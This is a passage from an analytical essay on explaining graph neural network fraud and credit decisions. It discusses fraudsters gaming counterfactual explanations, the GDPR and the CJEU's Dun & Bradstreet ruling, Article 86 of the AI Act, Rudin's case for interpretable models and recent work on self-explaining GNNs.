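A fraudster can use an explanation to get a different prediction, just as an honest customer can. *Recourse for reclamation* lists strategic manipulation among the concepts closely related to recourse. Paying off a debt makes a borrower safer, but transacting with two strangers who have clean records changes only the prediction.

Fraudsters already hide among legitimate accounts without explanations. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes detectors built to catch fraudsters despite this camouflage, and Grad is also designed to detect disguised fraudsters. Explanations would make the camouflage easier by revealing how many legitimate contacts an account needs to avoid detection.

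A platform can reduce this risk by explaining decisions only through a person's past dealings, which are hard to fake afterwards. It can also limit how many explanations one person receives, or send the full explanation to an independent reviewer. None of these measures works completely, since someone who controls many accounts can compare their explanations. The better long-term fix is a model that is harder to dilute. This would also make the uninformative counterfactuals larger, and so less likely to be chosen.

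### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its Article 22 lets people contest many such decisions and ask for human intervention. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A score can count as such a decision even when another company acts on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that automated credit scoring qualifies if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter a contract. A fraud label that automatically blocks an account would probably qualify too, but one that only sends a case to an analyst might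 not, unless the analyst nearly always follows it.

In February 2025 the Court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

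The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court came close to endorsing counterfactuals but did not require them. It said the national court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result.

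A graph counterfactual only partly fits this description. U's links are data about its holder, so "without your links to a and b, the result would have been different" describes a variation in personal data. But a minimal counterfactual shows only one variation, and for U it leaves out c. A few different counterfactuals, with a statement that the model uses reports against a person's contacts, would come closer to explaining the principles applied. The counterfactual "if you had dealt with two strangers" looks weaker because it doesn't tell the holder which of their data counted against them.

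The flags on a and b are data about other people. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation contains third parties' data or trade secrets must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved. So a platform couldn't refuse to explain U's label merely because the explanation mentions other accounts or might help fraudsters, though other laws may restrict what it discloses during a fraud investigation. Going through an authority or court protects a and b better than sending the counterfactual straight to U's holder, but it is slow for somebody locked out of an account.

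### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation.

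The Digital Omnibus leaves it unclear whether people can already use Article 86. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change its text. But the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and Section 1 contains the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. One could argue that people can already use Article 86 because Annex III lists the systems, or that no system counts as high-risk until the rule applies. The Omnibus also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before 2 December 2027 from the Act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

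The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. The annex covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't list account moderation or friend recommendation. The holder of U would therefore probably have no claim under Article 86, but a loan applicant whose credit score depended on their contacts could have one.

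For that applicant, a graph counterfactual could show some main elements of the decision, such as the links that lowered the score. It couldn't show the system's role, which depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a loan officer may overrule the score and how often that happens. The lender would have to explain those separately.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2019, argues that people should not have to rely on explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions at all. Her argument has several premises:

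- Interpretable models can often match black boxes. Where data are structured and have meaningful features, Rudin finds that the accuracy gap is usually small. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.
- An explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
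- Even an accurate explanation may leave out so much that it doesn't make sense of the decision.
- A judge or doctor who can't see how a model weighs its inputs has trouble combining its output with information that the model lacks.
- Complicated systems with many inputs invite mistakes, such as typing errors, that are hard to notice.

She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

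The premise about faithfulness applies less to counterfactuals than to most explanations. If an explainer runs the target model on the edited graph and the label changes, the counterfactual is exactly true of the model for that input. The premise about omissions applies more, because a minimal counterfactual leaves out nearly everything by design. The averaging model is an example of what Rudin prefers. Its rule can be stated in one sentence and explains every decision, including U's and V's. It would probably also meet the Court's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation better than any single counterfactual.

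### Replies to Rudin

One reply is that interpretable models may be less accurate on graphs. Transaction data doesn't have a column for each meaningful pattern, and a GNN learns patterns that nobody has defined. *Grad*'s live results show a large gain over the models already in service, but at least one of those models was also graph-based, so the results don't show how an interpretable model would have done. On Weixin Pay users who looked normal but later turned fraudulent, however, a method that used no graph had a slightly higher AUC than the GNN.

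Alipay has also deployed something between the two. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds and selects explicit graph features, such as the share of an account's contacts that have been reported, partly because the vectors a GNN produces have no clear meaning that risk analysts can check. Explicit features remove one source of opacity, although the final model may still combine them in ways that are hard to interpret. The system processes millions of accounts a day, which weakens the claim that companies with large payment networks have no alternative to GNNs.

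Another reply is that black boxes are already making decisions, and the people affected need explanations now, whatever the platform should have built. Rudin answers that explanations can perpetuate bad practice by making black boxes seem acceptable. Both points can be true. A regulator could require explanations for existing systems while asking companies to show that an interpretable model performs worse before they deploy a new black box.

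Outside auditors have the strongest reply to Rudin's argument, because they can't replace the model. Her argument is about what companies should build, so it gives auditors no reason to stop testing the models companies already have. If a platform allows only queries, finding edits that change the label is one of the few ways to learn how its model behaves.

### GNNs built to explain themselves

Self-explaining GNNs try to avoid the choice between a black box and a simple model. Typically, one part of the model selects a subgraph and another makes the prediction from that subgraph, which serves as the explanation. Recent work casts doubt on how far users can trust these explanations.

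Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, analyse what popular models of this type return. They find that it is often a "trivial explanation", the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction, which is also the definition of a factual explanation. They compare this with faithfulness, which requires an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. Their measure is the harmonic mean of the two properties,

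$$\text{Faith}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Suf}\cdot\text{Nec}}{\text{Suf}+\text{Nec}},$$

which is 0 if either property is 0. They prove that for some tasks trivial explanations have no faithfulness at all. U's link to a shows how this can happen, since it is enough for U's label but not necessary for it. If one measures necessity by whether the label changes, it is 0, and so is the faithfulness.

*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) reports that copies of the same model trained from different random starting points give different explanations, and attributes this to weak pressure to keep explanations short. Someone contesting a decision might therefore get the same label but a different explanation after the model is retrained. Related research has found that a self-explaining GNN can also mark different parts as important when it receives its own explanation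 as input, and *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) investigates the cause.

Other researchers explain whole classes instead of single predictions. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) applies the same tests of necessity and sufficiency to the subgraphs that supposedly characterise a class. On a payment platform, such an explanation could show what makes accounts suspicious in general without naming anybody's contacts. But the datasets include the molecule sets MUTAG, Mutagenicity and BACE, and good results on molecules would be weak evidence that the method works on accounts whose owners are trying to avoid detection.

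Azzolin and colleagues propose combining a self-explaining GNN with a second component that learns simple, readable rules, so that the model can use either or both. In their experiments, even a basic version recovered short rules and predicted about as well as, or better than, common self-explaining GNNs. This second component should be able to learn the averaging model's rule, since that rule depends on a proportion and no single subgraph can express it.
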